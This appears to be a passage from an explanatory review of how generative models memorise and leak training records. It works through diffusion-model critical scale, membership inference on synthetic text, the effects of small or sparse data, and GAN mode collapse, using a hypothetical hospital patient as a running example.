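Suppose the hospital feeds the woman's record into this denoiser, then repeatedly feeds the result back in at a fixed noise level. At a low level, the other patients have almost no weight, so her record comes back unchanged. At a high level, they shift the average away from her record, and the output ends up among the heart patients. The critical scale of a record is the highest noise level at which repeated denoising leaves it close to where it started. For a typical heart patient this scale is low, because similar records nearby shift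 the average even at low noise levels.

López Amado and colleagues derive the scale for a simple case in which a record makes up a share θ of the data, no more than half, and all the other records sit at a single point at distance *d*. For small θ,

$$\sigma_c\approx\frac{d}{\sqrt{2\log(1/\theta)}}$$

For one record in 10,000, θ is 1/10,000 and the formula gives a scale of 0.233*d*. Doubling the distance *d* doubles the scale, but doubling θ by adding a second copy of the record raises it by only about 4%, to 0.242*d*. The formula overstates the scale, since the exact value at θ = 1/10,000 is 0.83 times as large, or about 0.19*d*. Even if the record's share grows a thousandfold, to a tenth of the data, the exact scale is only about 0.30*d*.

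A perfectly fitted diffusion model reproduces each training record in proportion to its share of the training data, regardless of its distance from other records. A record with θ = 1/10,000 therefore makes up one output in 10,000, and a second copy doubles that. The lone record in the kernel density example also appeared in proportion to its share, despite its high leave-one-out score.

Real networks fit less perfectly, so López Amado and colleagues tested the theory by adding outliers to the training data. They trained two models on the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, plus pictures from four sources: unused CIFAR-10 photographs, photographs of other kinds of object from CIFAR-100, house numbers from SVHN, and colourised handwritten digits from MNIST. Each model received a different 36 pictures from every source, each repeated between 1 and 32 times. A further 100 pictures per source were held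 out from both models. The researchers then drew 100,000 samples from each model to look for copies, and separately computed the critical scale of every picture. They flagged a picture if its scale was higher than that of 95% of the held-out pictures from the same source, which gives a false alarm rate of about 5%.

| Source of the added pictures | Copies needed to find them by sampling | Copies needed to flag them by critical scale | Share flagged among those never sampled |
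|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | about 8 | 8 | 25.6% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | about 8 | 8 | 22.0% |
| SVHN house numbers | about 8 | 4 | 48.6% |
| Colour MNIST digits | about 8 | 1 | 88.2% |

Sampling produced copies of a picture only if it had about eight or more duplicates in the training data, however unusual it was. The critical scale flagged pictures with fewer copies the more they differed from the rest of the training data, including 8 of the 12 coloured digits that appeared only once. In these networks, doubling a picture's distance to the other images multiplied the scale by about 4.25, and doubling its number of copies multiplied it by about 1.5. Both effects were stronger than in the perfect denoiser, partly because each extra copy also adds training steps on that picture.

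These detection rates depend partly on how far a picture may move and still count as unchanged. López Amado and colleagues set this tolerance in advance, but it was useful only for the coloured digits, so they chose another after trying a range of values. The digits also differed from the photographs in brightness and texture more than the researchers wanted. Comparing the two models is more reliable because the picture and the tolerance stay the same. Among images included once, the scale was about three times as high in the model trained on them for coloured digits, but only 2% higher for CIFAR-10 photographs.

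Another of their experiments isolates the effect of duplication. They repeated 64 CIFAR-10 images between 2 and 800 times in the full training set, making up about a fifth of it. A third of the 50,000 generated images were copies of these 64. The median critical scale was 0.14 for training images that appeared once, almost the same as for images outside the training set. It jumped to about 1.04 at eight copies, then rose by a factor of only 1.38 by 800 copies. Once a model has strongly memorised an image, further copies mainly make it appear more often in the output.

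The hospital's patient resembles the coloured digits because she is far from everyone else and her record appears once. A diffusion model might therefore memorise her record strongly but almost never generate it in an ordinary release. Query access could make the record appear more often, because in the exact denoiser a caption or other condition changes only the weights of the training records, just as duplication does. If a customer can request "female, 31, this postcode" and only her record matches, its share of the weight rises from one in 5,000 to nearly all of it, and its rarity no longer keeps it out of the output.

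### Unusual text in a model and in its output

An attacker who sees only synthetic data may detect that a record was in the training data, even if the synthetic data don't copy it. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) tested how this depends on how unusual the record is. They further trained Mistral-7B, a language model with about seven billion parameters, on excerpts from film reviews or on news articles. For each model, they prepared 1,000 test records, called canaries, and inserted a random half of them into the training data. The model then generated synthetic reviews or articles from ordinary prompts, such as a request for a sentence with positive sentiment.

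The study compares two attackers, one that can query the model for the probability it assigns to a canary and one that has only the synthetic text. The second attacker counts how often each word follows another in that text and uses the counts to calculate the canary's probability. Both compare their result with results from four reference models whose training data they know. An attack's score is the chance that it ranks a canary from the training data above one that was left out, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1.

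Perplexity, used here to measure how unusual a text is, is higher when a language model assigns the text a lower probability. When canaries with a perplexity of 250 were each inserted 12 times into the film reviews, the attack had a success rate of 0.999 against the model and 0.62 against the synthetic text. With ordinary reviews as canaries, the rate fell to 0.911 against the model but rose to 0.741 against the synthetic text. For the news articles, the attack on the synthetic text also did better with ordinary canaries (0.676) than with unusual ones (0.654), while the attack on the model succeeded almost every time with either.

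The ordinary film reviews had 30 words and all the other canaries had 50, so their results are not perfectly comparable. But Meeus and colleagues also varied the perplexity of canaries of equal length, up to effectively random words. As perplexity rose, the attack on the model kept improving, while the attack on the synthetic text improved at first, then weakened and finally did little better than guessing. Their explanation is that the model has stored the strange text but rarely uses it when the prompt asks for a normal film review.

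A canary needed 8 to 16 times as many repetitions to be as exposed through the synthetic text as through the model. With film reviews, an attacker with the synthetic text needed 16 copies to do about as well as an attacker with the model did with two. If the attackers could tolerate only very few false alarms, the attacker with the model needed just one copy to match the other's success with 16.

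The synthetic text seldom leaked records word for word. Typical four-word sequences from the canaries did not occur in the synthetic reviews, whether or not the canary had been in the training data. For the canary that the attack identified with most confidence, the longest matching passage was 52 of 296 characters. Most of the evidence came from slight changes in how often word pairs occurred. Scores from the two attacks were weakly correlated, at 0.20 for reviews and 0.23 for news, so a test on the model is a poor guide to whose records its output exposes.

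The most exposed canaries in the synthetic reviews began with 30 ordinary words and continued with unusual ones. They had a success rate of 0.760, compared with 0.673 for canaries of the same overall perplexity without an ordinary opening and 0.741 for ordinary reviews. An ordinary opening can lead the model to start reproducing the canary, and the unusual ending is recognisable in the output. The advantage was less consistent for news, where a 20-word opening raised the success rate but a 10-word opening lowered it. A discharge letter that begins with standard phrases and then describes a rare illness might similarly be more exposed than one that is unusual throughout.

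These tests favour the attacker, because Meeus and colleagues repeated most canaries 12 or 16 times and assumed that the attackers knew the rest of the training data. A letter that occurs only once would leave a fainter trace.

### How far the three questions settle the dispute

Much of the disagreement disappears once each result is matched to what the researchers measured.

| Measurement | Question | Records most affected |
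|---|---|---|
| Critical scale with and without the record in training (López Amado and colleagues) | Did the record change the model? | Isolated images and images with many copies |
| Membership inference with access to the model (Nasr and colleagues, Meeus and colleagues) | Can an observer detect it? | Images and texts unlike the rest |
| Time of the first copy (Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues) | Does the model reproduce it? | Records with common features |
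| Copies among 100,000 samples (López Amado and colleagues) | Does the model reproduce it? | Images with about eight or more copies, however unusual |
| Membership inference from synthetic text (Meeus and colleagues) | Can an observer detect it? | Ordinary and moderately unusual texts |

Findings that memorised text is often rare partly fit this division. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measure the memorisation of a text *x* in bits, as the amount by which a trained model shortens the text's compressed form beyond what a reference model achieves. They estimate it from the probabilities that the two models assign to the text:

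$$\mathrm{mem}(x)=\log_2\frac{\max\{p_{\text{trained}}(x),\,p_{\text{reference}}(x)\}}{p_{\text{reference}}(x)}$$

The reference model is usually larger and trained on much more data, and it is used to estimate how well a model could predict the text from general patterns. A text with 20 bits of memorisation is about a million times as likely under the trained model as under the reference model. The measure is thus close to the leave-one-out score, and it shows how much the model depends on a text, not what the model outputs.

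The measure also has a higher maximum for rare text. No probability can exceed one, so if the reference model assigns a sentence a probability of one in 1,000, the sentence can have at most 10 bits of memorisation, whereas a string of rare names might have hundreds. Common text therefore cannot rank high on this measure, even if the model produces it constantly.

Morris and colleagues found that whether a model reproduces a training text does not reliably indicate whether it has memorised that text. In some of their models, membership inference scored 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but the researchers could not extract any training text by supplying its first 32 tokens (words or parts of words). When the training set was large and free of duplicates, they could extract some training texts, but they could complete unseen texts in the same way about equally often. The successful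 extractions therefore resulted from generalisation, much like the synthetic row that happens to match a 70-year-old heart patient.

This does not explain all the evidence on rare text. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues cite studies by Morris and colleagues, Carlini and colleagues, and Aerni and colleagues (2025) as finding that rare or atypical texts are overrepresented among memorised samples. They describe the last two studies as mainly counting verbatim reproduction, which is also what they studied in diffusion models. The type of model may matter, since language models generate text one token at a time, and it is not yet known whether they too copy typical records first. The prompt may also matter, because an attacker who supplies the opening of a rare text has already singled it out, much as a very specific caption does.

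Even among diffusion models, the results on reproduction differ. Merger and Goldt found that isolated CIFAR-10 images reappeared more often than others, Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues found that typical portraits reappeared first, and in the planted-outlier experiment unusualness made no visible difference to sampling. Each of the three original predictions has some support. The results may differ partly because Merger and Goldt counted outputs that lay much closer to one training image than to any other, which favours isolated images. But the portrait experiment used a similar rule and produced the opposite result.

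A more likely reason is that these studies define rarity differently. Merger and Goldt measured distance between images, while Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues measured how common a portrait's attributes were. An image can be far from all others even though each of its attributes is common, or have rare attributes but close neighbours. Scoring the same training images on both measures and recording how early and how often one model copies them would show which kind of rarity matters.

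The results on synthetic text also seem to contradict the earlier work by Stadler and colleagues, whose attacker identified outliers from a single synthetic table. The format of the data may explain the difference. Their attack relied on summary statistics, and one extreme value can noticeably shift the average or range of a column. One strange review adds only a few word pairs to a collection of nearly 700,000 words, and the prompts rarely elicit those pairs. If this is right, a synthetic table with columns for age and diagnosis exposes the 31-year-old woman more than a collection of synthetic discharge letters does.

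## How small and sparse datasets increase copying

A generator depends more on a record when the training data contain few others like it. This can happen because the whole dataset is small, because one part of it has few records, or because each record has so many attributes that hardly any two records are similar. All three are called "small data", but they need different remedies. Collecting more records helps when the whole dataset is small, but may do little for a person with a very rare illness.

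The causes correspond to different parts of Merger and Goldt's local criterion, *P* × *p*<sub>in</sub>(*x*), which multiplies the number of records by the chance that a given record falls near *x*. In a small dataset *P* is low, so every record has fewer neighbours. In a sparse region *p*<sub>in</sub> is low, even if *P* is large. Extra attributes lower *p*<sub>in</sub> for almost every record, because two records must agree on more values to count as close.

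### Few records overall

The kernel density example had 1,000 records, 999 of them from a standard normal distribution. With only 49 normal records and one more whose position varies, and the same bandwidth of 0.1, the leave-one-out scores are higher everywhere:

| Position of the last record | Score among 1,000 records | Score among 50 records |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 2.9 |
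| 6 | 13 | 16 |

A record at 0 now raises the density at its own position by about 18%, compared with 1% before. The record at 6 had no neighbours even in the larger dataset, so its score grows by only 3. In a small dataset, the model depends noticeably on ordinary people's records as well as on those of outliers.

The output changes more for the lone record, whose kernel now produces 2% of the samples, up from 0.1%. A release of 50 synthetic values has about a 64% chance of including at least one value from that kernel, compared with 5% when the estimate had 1,000 records.

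A careful statistician would widen the kernels for a smaller dataset, commonly by making the bandwidth proportional to *n*<sup>−1/5</sup>, which here gives about 0.18. That roughly halves the central record's score, to 0.09. The lone record's kernel still produces 2% of the samples, but they are more spread out.

### Many attributes per record

Suppose a dataset has *N* records with *k* yes-or-no attributes, and every combination of answers is equally likely. The chance that nobody else shares a given person's combination is

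$$P(\text{unique})=\left(1-2^{-k}\right)^{N-1}$$

In a dataset of 10,000 records, 10 binary attributes give 1,024 possible combinations, so each person shares theirs with about ten others on average, and the expected number of people with a unique combination is less than one. With 13 attributes, about 30% of people are unique, with 15 about 74%, and with 20 about 99%. Each new attribute halves the expected number of matches. To have as many matches with 20 attributes as with 10, the dataset would need about ten million records.

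A unique record can still have close matches in the data. With 20 attributes, about 87% of these people differ from someone else by at most two answers, and a generator can learn from such near matches. In an evenly spread dataset, nobody is an outlier because everyone is in much the same position.

In real data, some combinations of attributes are much more common than others. The GAN-Leaks experiments by Chen and colleagues used a medical table of 46,520 intensive care patients with 1,071 yes-or-no attributes each. If all combinations were equally likely, two identical patients would be practically impossible. But removing repeated records left 41,307, so at least 11% of the patients had the same values as someone else. Patients with common combinations are protected because others share their values, but a few rare traits can make a patient unique. Three unrelated traits, each present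 in 1% of people, occur together in one person in a million, so a patient with all three has a 99% chance of being the only one among 10,000.

### Few records in one region

A large dataset can still be sparse around one person. If the hospital pools its records with 99 similar hospitals, the dataset grows to 500,000 patients and the number of heart patients rises from 4,900 to about 490,000. But if the 31-year-old woman's combination of age, illness and postcode occurs once in a million people, there is still about a 61% chance that nobody else in the pooled data shares it.

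Tumours in brain images show the same effect. *Generating multi-pathological and multi-modal images and labels for brain MRI* (2024) compared synthetic maps of brain structures with the closest real ones. The researchers judged that the model had not memorised the maps, but the synthetic tumours resembled training samples more than the synthetic healthy anatomy did. The training data contained many tumours, but each had its own shape and position, so the researchers liken them to outliers.

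*Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models* cites a 2023 study by Yoon and colleagues, who found that models are more likely to memorise members of small classes when class sizes are severely unequal. A hospital's 99 children may therefore be more exposed than its heart patients, even though the children are not outliers among themselves.

Average results for a large dataset can hide people at high risk. Physics World reported in 2026 on a study in *Nature* in which Moritz Knolle of the Technical University of Munich and colleagues attacked medical AI models and estimated the risk for each patient separately. Earlier studies had only averaged over all patients. The data included 21,799 electrocardiograms and 377,110 chest X-rays. Imperial College London, whose researchers took part, says the results show that standard evaluations can miss serious risks to individuals, particularly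 those from under-represented groups. The study concerns medical AI models broadly, so it is only indirect evidence about generators.

### When diffusion models start to copy

A diffusion model that fitted its training data perfectly would output only training records, as the exact denoiser does. Developers stop training long before that point, so the amount of copying depends on how quickly a model approaches the perfect fit.

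In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained networks with about four million parameters on between 128 and 32,768 greyscale portraits from CelebA and generated 10,000 images at regular points during training. They counted copies using the same one-third rule as Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues.

They found two separate training times. The models began to generate good images after about 100,000 steps, however many portraits they had trained on. Copies appeared only after about 300 steps for every portrait in the dataset:

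$$\tau_{\text{gen}}\approx 100{,}000\qquad\qquad \tau_{\text{mem}}\approx 300\,n$$

For 1,024 portraits, this puts the start of copying at about 307,000 steps. The model produced no copies at 190,000 steps, but 47.2% of its output was copies at 1.62 million steps. A developer who stops training after the images become good but before copying starts gets good new images, and this interval widens as the dataset grows. By the same figures, the interval disappears at about 330 portraits. With fewer than that, copying starts before the images are good, so no stopping point gives good images without copying.

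Larger networks reached both times sooner, by about the same factor, so the dataset size at which the two times coincide hardly changed between one million and 16 million parameters. Bonnaire and colleagues also describe a dataset size, which depends on the network, above which the network cannot form a separate peak for every record and copying does not begin however long training lasts. With 32,768 portraits, the model fitted new images almost as well as its training images even after 11 million steps.

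To explain the delay, Bonnaire and colleagues analysed a simplified network in which only the last layer is trained. Its training splits into independent directions, and the time to learn each one is proportional to *p*/λ, where *p* is the number of hidden units and λ is the direction's eigenvalue. For the directions that describe the overall distribution, λ is proportional to *p*, so the learning time does not depend on the dataset. For the directions that separate individual training records, the smallest λ is roughly proportional to *p*/*n* if *p* is much larger than the number of records *n*, so the learning time grows in proportion to *n*. Intuitively, a function with a peak on every record becomes more jagged as records are added, and neural networks tend to learn smooth functions first.

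### Dataset size and repeated training passes

A simpler possible explanation is that copying begins once a model has been trained on each image enough times. Each training step in these experiments used at most 512 portraits, so after the same number of steps, a model with a larger dataset had been trained on each portrait fewer times. With batches of 512, 300 steps for each portrait in the dataset amount to about 154,000 uses of each portrait, whatever the size of the dataset.

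Bonnaire and colleagues tested whether more data delays copying even when repetition is the same. They trained models on 128 to 512 portraits and used the whole dataset in every step, so models trained for the same number of steps had used each of their portraits equally often. The number of steps before copying began still grew in proportion to the size of the dataset.

Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2024), in *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*, made a similar comparison with medical images. They trained diffusion models on 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 X-rays, with the same number of passes through the data each time. The share of training images that reappeared in the output fell from about 54% to 33% and then to 18% as the dataset grew. For brain scans, the share fell from 14% with 1,000 images to 7% with 5,000.

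The researchers then gave every model the same number of training steps, so models with more data made fewer passes through it. With 20,000 X-rays, 5.7% of images were copied, compared with 17.7% when every model made the same number of passes. With 5,000 brain scans, the figures were 4.2% and 7.4%. Both the size of the dataset and the number of passes therefore matter. The 5.7% and 4.2% are low enough that false alarms from the copy detector may account for much of them.

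Each patient's risk fell as the datasets grew, but the number of patients exposed rose. With the same number of passes over the data, the number of X-rays copied rose from about 2,700 to 3,500 as the training set grew from 5,000 to 20,000, and the number of brain scans copied rose from 143 to 368. The hospital would therefore have had more patients to notify.

The figure of 300 steps per record does not transfer to other models. Bonnaire and colleagues mostly used a basic training algorithm. When they used Adam, which is more common in practice, in a test on artificial data, both times came after far fewer steps. Stopping before the first copies appear also does not ensure that an outlier is safe, because its record may already have changed the model.

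### Earlier results from GANs

Dataset size affects copying in GANs as well as diffusion models, as shown by results from 2020 and 2021, when GANs were the leading image generators. These results are now mainly of historical interest. Feng, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *When do GANs replicate?*, found that BigGAN and StyleGAN2, two of the best GANs, copied training images when the dataset was small enough. At the time, most researchers believed that GANs trained in the normal way did not copy.

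They trained the two GANs on random subsets of portraits, flower pictures and bedroom scenes, with between 200 and 30,000 images in each. From every trained model they generated 1,024 images and counted those whose pixels came within a fixed distance of a training image. The share of copies fell steeply as the subsets grew. It also fell with complexity, which they estimated as the number of independent ways in which the images of a subset vary. The curve they fitted was

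$$\text{copy rate}=a^{\,bm-c}$$

where *m* is the complexity. The value of *a* was between 0.96 and 0.98 and that of *c* was about 100 in all six combinations of GAN and dataset, so only *b* differed much. Feng and colleagues could therefore estimate *b* from one small subset and predict the copy rate for larger ones, usually to within a few percentage points. Predicting how many images are needed to reach a given copy rate was harder. The typical error was about 1,600 images, but for BigGAN it was about 22,000 on portraits and 15 million on bedrooms.

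The effects of size and complexity overlap in this experiment, because larger subsets contain more varied images. Feng and colleagues describe the copy rate as declining exponentially with both, but they also found that complexity grows with the logarithm of size. Their formula therefore implies that each doubling of the dataset divides the copy rate by the same factor, which is slower than exponential decline.

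Extra detail leaves a record with fewer close matches, as in the attribute example, but it also gives the model more to reproduce before the output counts as a copy. The result on complexity is therefore consistent with that example. The fixed distance limit also makes copies of complicated pictures less likely to be counted, since a recognisable copy of one can differ from the original in more pixels than a copy of a simple picture.

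Image quality can be a misleading way to judge a model, because the good images from the smallest datasets were mostly copies. In three of the six combinations, people rated the images highly for the smallest datasets, lower for medium ones and higher again for the largest. The other three showed only half of this pattern.

Chen and colleagues had already varied the size of the training set, but they measured how well an attacker could detect training records. Their attacker collected roughly as many synthetic records as there were training records and checked how close the nearest one was to the target. With up to 512 CelebA portraits, this attack was almost perfect, scoring above 0.95 against both GANs they tested. It weakened as the training set grew.

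An attacker with the model's parameters did better, and still succeeded against models trained on 20,000 portraits. The same attack was no longer effective above 8,192 records on the intensive care table, or above 2,048 on a dataset of people's locations. Chen and colleagues attribute these limits to the strong similarity between people inside and outside the training data. The intensive care records were all different, which again shows that a unique record may have close neighbours.

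One experiment from the same period gave the opposite result. Tang (2020), in *Lessons Learned from the Training of GANs on Artificial Datasets*, trained a combination of three generators and three discriminators on points from three clusters in 1,024 dimensions. With fewer training points, the output was further from the training set, although overfitting should have brought it closer. Tang suggests that the discriminators memorised the small training set and rejected everything else too easily, so the generators learned little from the discriminators' ratings. In 2020 Aila and others at Nvidia likewise reported that too little data typically makes the discriminator overfit until training breaks down.

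These results conflict less than they appear to. Tang measured the distance between the output and the training set as a whole, which would also be large for a GAN that copied a few points and missed the rest. Small datasets can cause this kind of mode collapse. The artificial points also had 1,024 independent dimensions, far more than portraits have, and according to Feng and colleagues, copying is rarer for complex data. A small dataset can therefore make a GAN either copy its training records or fail to learn them, and records can leak even when the output as a whole is far from the training set.

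### Copy rates in medical images

Medical researchers often have to work with small datasets. Fallah and Herzog (2026) note in *Conditional Latent Diffusion for Synthetic Brain MRI in Alzheimer's Disease* that many collections of brain scans from Alzheimer's research include only a few hundred participants. They trained their own diffusion model on 295.

The most extensive measurements come from Dar and colleagues, who trained diffusion models on four kinds of medical image. Each model then generated as many images as it had trained on. To find copies, the researchers trained a separate network to recognise an image even after rotation, flipping or a change in contrast. The results for the software that radiologists rated best overall were:

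| Images | Training images | Training images copied | Outputs that were copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart arteries (3D CT) | 242 | 40.5% | 83.1% |
| Knees (3D MRI) | 904 | 48.2% | 87.4% |
| Brains (3D MRI) | 1,000 | 30.8% | 51.0% |
| X-rays (2D) | 10,000 | 32.6% | 54.5% |

The rates do not fall steadily with dataset size, because the images and the training also differed. Comparisons within one kind of image are better evidence of the effect of size. Those comparisons used a detector trained on larger sets, which is one reason their rates differ from those in the table.

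The model copied some patients' images more than others. If 83.1% of the 242 outputs for heart arteries were copies, and each copy was equally likely to match any patient, they should have covered about 56% of the training images. They covered only 40.5%. The other three datasets show the same pattern. Dar and colleagues do not report whether the images copied most often were typical or unusual.

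The copies were not always exact. When two experts examined 50 detected X-ray copies, each rejected six and found small differences in most of the others, such as missing vessels. The detector also wrongly flagged 2.2% of brain scans and 5.9% of X-rays as copies when the researchers tested it on images that were not in the model's training data. These error rates are too low to explain the rates in the table.

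The amount of copying also depended on the type of model. A GAN trained on the same 10,000 X-rays produced reasonable images, and the few flagged as copies were false alarms. On the three sets of 3D images, a model that combined an autoencoder with an autoregressive network copied between 40% and 58% of the training images, more than the diffusion model did on each set. The X-rays it generated were too poor to contain recognisable copies.

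In *RELICT-NI*, Aydin, Koch and colleagues (2025) had two experts compare synthetic brain images with their closest matches in the training data. The experts judged that 45 of 50 images from a diffusion model trained on 774 CT scans were copies, as were five of 50 images from a GAN trained on 1,782 scans of blood vessels. These results don't isolate the effect of dataset size, because the models and the types of scan also differed. The CT scans came from only 387 patients, each scanned twice within 24 hours, so near duplicates probably increased the copying.

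Copy rates also miss images that a model has strongly memorised but did not happen to generate, as Ma, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *An Inversion-based Measure of Memorization for Diffusion Models*.

### Small health tables

Comparable copy rates for small health tables are scarce. *Addressing the Challenges in Using Synthetic Data for Health Research* (2026) cites a review by Kaabachi and colleagues, who found that most published studies of synthetic data do not evaluate privacy risk.

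Recent results mostly concern detection. *An integrated evaluation framework for synthetic clinical data in severely imbalanced settings* (2026) reports membership inference tests on synthetic tables for four diseases, including stroke. The generators were a VAE and CTGAN, a GAN designed for tables. The attack scored between 0.496 and 0.502, no better than guessing. This is reassuring for the average patient but is weak evidence about isolated ones.

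Small tables are also harder to test for leaks. *Community benchmarking of generative models for privacy-preserving synthetic bulk RNA-seq data generation* (2026) compares generators of gene activity data, which have many attributes for each patient. Some of the attacks it uses need a reference set of real records that the generator did not train on. The breast cancer dataset was too small to spare any, so the researchers could run these attacks only on a larger dataset that combined several sources. A hospital with a small patient dataset may likewise have fewer ways to check its generator for leaks, even though the generator is more likely to leak.

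## How mode collapse changes which records are exposed

Too little data can also cause mode collapse, in which some kinds of record disappear from the output. If the hospital's generator produces only heart patients, no synthetic row resembles the 31-year-old woman, which might seem to protect her. But heart patients then fill all the rows, so if the generator copies training records, each heart patient's record appears more often.

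### How adversarial training leads to collapse

A standard discriminator scores each record separately, and the generator learns only from the scores of records it has produced. Collapse can then develop in steps:

1. Early in training most of the output looks false, but a few random inputs happen to give records that resemble heart patients, and the discriminator scores these higher.
2. Training adjusts the generator so that more inputs lead to such records. A record's score takes no account of how many similar ones the generator has just made, so repetition has no immediate penalty.
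3. The discriminator trains on the new output, in which records of this kind are now often synthetic, and their scores fall.
4. The generator either spreads its output more widely or moves most of it to another kind of record that the discriminator currently scores too highly. If it moves, the cycle starts again, and the kinds missing from the finished model depend partly on when training stops.

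*Generative Adversarial User Privacy in Lossy Single-Server Information Retrieval* (2020) describes mode collapse as a generator repeatedly producing an output that exploits a weak point of the discriminator.

The third step corrects the imbalance only if the discriminator can detect it. For a fixed generator, the best possible score at a record *x* is

$$D^*(x)=\frac{p_{\text{real}}(x)}{p_{\text{real}}(x)+p_{\text{synthetic}}(x)}$$

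If a generator is perfect, the best possible discriminator scores every record 0.5. If the hospital's generator produces the full variety of heart patients but no children and nobody like the woman, the records it generates score 0.495. If it leaves out only the woman, they score 0.49995. The best possible discriminator would give her own record a score of 1, but this doesn't affect the generator until it produces something close to her. No real discriminator can measure such small differences from 0.5, so rare kinds of record are the easiest to lose.

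Training on small random batches adds to the problem. Yazici, Foo and colleagues (2020) argue in *Empirical Analysis of Overfitting and Mode Drop in GAN Training* that early on, the difference between real and synthetic data is larger than the sampling noise, so the generator improves. Later the noise dominates, the discriminator picks up superficial differences, and the generator stops improving before it has covered all the data. With batches of 50, the woman's record would be used in only about one update in 100.

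One explanation for mode collapse from earlier research is that the generator's random inputs usually come from a single bell curve, while the hospital's patients form separate clusters. A generator that covers both clusters has to turn some of the inputs in between into unrealistic patients, and it can avoid this by dropping a cluster.

An experiment supports the idea that scoring records separately contributes to collapse. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Diagnosis and Calibration on GAN Intra-Mode Collapse*, compared a GAN trained on portraits with a version whose discriminator receives four images at once and can therefore detect repetition. They measured how crowded the output was around a given face, from 0 if no other generated face resembled it to 1 if all were identical to it. Using four images at once reduced collapse but did not remove it, as the average fell from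 0.62 to 0.54 and the highest value from 0.84 to 0.73.

### When the discriminator memorises its data

The discriminator receives the same real records repeatedly. If the dataset is small and the network is large, the discriminator can learn to recognise each training record, giving those records high scores and everything else low scores, including realistic records of new patients. Its scores then peak sharply at the training records and are nearly constant between them.

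A memorising discriminator can cause mode collapse, copying or both, depending on where the generator's output lies. Where the discriminator's scores are flat, they give the generator no useful direction, so it may keep producing the same few kinds of record, or training may break down. Near a peak, the scores rise towards one training record, and following them leads the generator to copy it. Many random inputs can lead to the same peak because the discriminator does not directly penalise repetition.

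Feng and colleagues describe the limiting case in which the training set is a single image. The generator must map every random input to that image, so its output copies the training data completely and has no variety. It covers the whole training set but almost none of the population.

The remedy proposed by Aila and others at Nvidia is evidence that the discriminator's memorisation causes at least the breakdown. They randomly altered the images shown to the discriminator, which makes individual images harder to memorise, and left the training objective and the networks unchanged. GANs then gave good results with a few thousand images, often matching earlier results that had needed about ten times as many. However, better images do not show that copying also fell.

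Memorisation by the discriminator and copying by the generator need separate measurements, because the discriminator can show signs of memorisation even when the generator shows no signs of copying. *Preserving Privacy in GANs Against Membership Inference Attack* (2023) describes the usual measurements. For the discriminator, researchers compare its scores on training records and on unseen records. For the generator, they check whether its output lies closer to the training data than unseen real records do.

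On this account, too little data can cause both mode collapse and copying, but collapse does not itself cause copying. Either can also occur without the other, as the next example shows.

### Four generators

Suppose a training set has 1,000 people. Ten common groups have 99 members each, and the remaining 10 people are outliers. Each of four generators produces 1,000 records.

The first generator copies a training record at random each time and has no mode collapse. When a generator copies at random from *m* records and produces *N* outputs, the expected number of different people copied is

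$$m\left[1-\left(1-\frac{1}{m}\right)^{N}\right]$$

With *m* and *N* both 1,000, this is about 632. Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2020) also note in *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models* that a random resample contains about 1 − 1/*e* of the original records. The second generator also copies at random, but only from two of the common groups, so *m* is 198. The third produces 900 new records and 100 copies of one outlier. The fourth has collapsed to two common groups but produces only new records within them.

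| Generator | Copies among the 1,000 outputs | Different people copied | Copies per person copied | Outliers copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies everyone at random | 1,000 | about 632 | 1.6 | about 6 |
| Copies two groups only | 1,000 | about 197 | 5.1 | 0 |
| Mostly new records | 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| New records from two groups | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |

Under the first generator, each person's record, typical or outlier, appears once on average and has a 63% chance of appearing at least once. Under the second, the chance is more than 99% for members of the two surviving groups and zero for everyone else. Collapse leaves the number of copies unchanged but concentrates them on fewer people, and the outliers are safe from copying only because they are not in the surviving groups.

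A different collapse would expose one of the outliers. If the copier had kept one common group and one outlier, each of those 100 people would appear about ten times, and the outlier would almost certainly appear. The third generator exposes an outlier even though nine-tenths of its output is new.

The gap between the two copiers grows with the size of the release. In a release of 100 records, they expose about 95 and 79 people. In a release of 10,000, the first exposes practically all 1,000 people, while the second exposes at most 198, however large the release. Collapse therefore limits how many people a copier exposes, and the limit matters most when an attacker can draw many samples.

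Repetition also makes copies easier to notice. About 42% of the people copied by the first generator appear at least twice, compared with 97% for the second. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Carlini, Hayes and colleagues used repetition to find suspected copies. An attacker with no real records would notice 100 identical rows from the third generator. Repetition does not prove copying, though, because a generator can also collapse onto a record it has invented.

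These figures concern only reproduction. The fourth generator copies nobody, but its output may still reveal who was in the training data.

### Experiments that change the variety of the output

Meehan and colleagues call copying "orthogonal" to over-representation, in which a model produces too many samples from one region. They illustrate this with two models, which correspond to the first and fourth generators. One outputs a random resample of its training data, so it copies without over-representing any region. The other perfectly captures only one of two equal clusters, which over-represents that cluster but involves no copying.

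Meehan and colleagues also tested a real GAN, a BigGAN trained on ImageNet. Its users can trade variety for quality by redrawing any random input that falls too far from the centre of the bell curve. The researchers varied this cut-off without retraining the model, so the amount it had memorised stayed the same. For three kinds of picture (coffee, soap bubbles and schooners), they compared the generated images with real images that the model had not trained on. The generated images tended to lie closer to the training images than the unseen real ones did, until the cut-off was almost at its loosest.

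This suggests that reducing variety can bring the output of an unchanged model closer to its training data. But a low cut-off favours typical images, which have many close neighbours anyway. Meehan and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing within groups of similar images, but they had only 50 unseen images of each kind, enough for only three groups. Some of the closeness may therefore come from typical images rather than copying.

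Yazici and colleagues changed the training instead. They took 12,800 images from each of three datasets and gave the generator one fixed random input for every image. The data, networks and training objective stayed the same, while the amount of randomness varied, through either the batch size or noise added to the fixed inputs. They then measured the distance from generated images to the nearest training image, which is small when the model copies, and the distance from training images to the nearest generated image, which is large when the model drops some of them. The results for CIFAR-10, in average pixel difference on a scale of 0 to 255, were:

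| Training | From output to nearest training image | From training image to nearest output |
|---|---|---|
| Batches of 3,200 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Batches of 800 | 8.0 | 8.4 |
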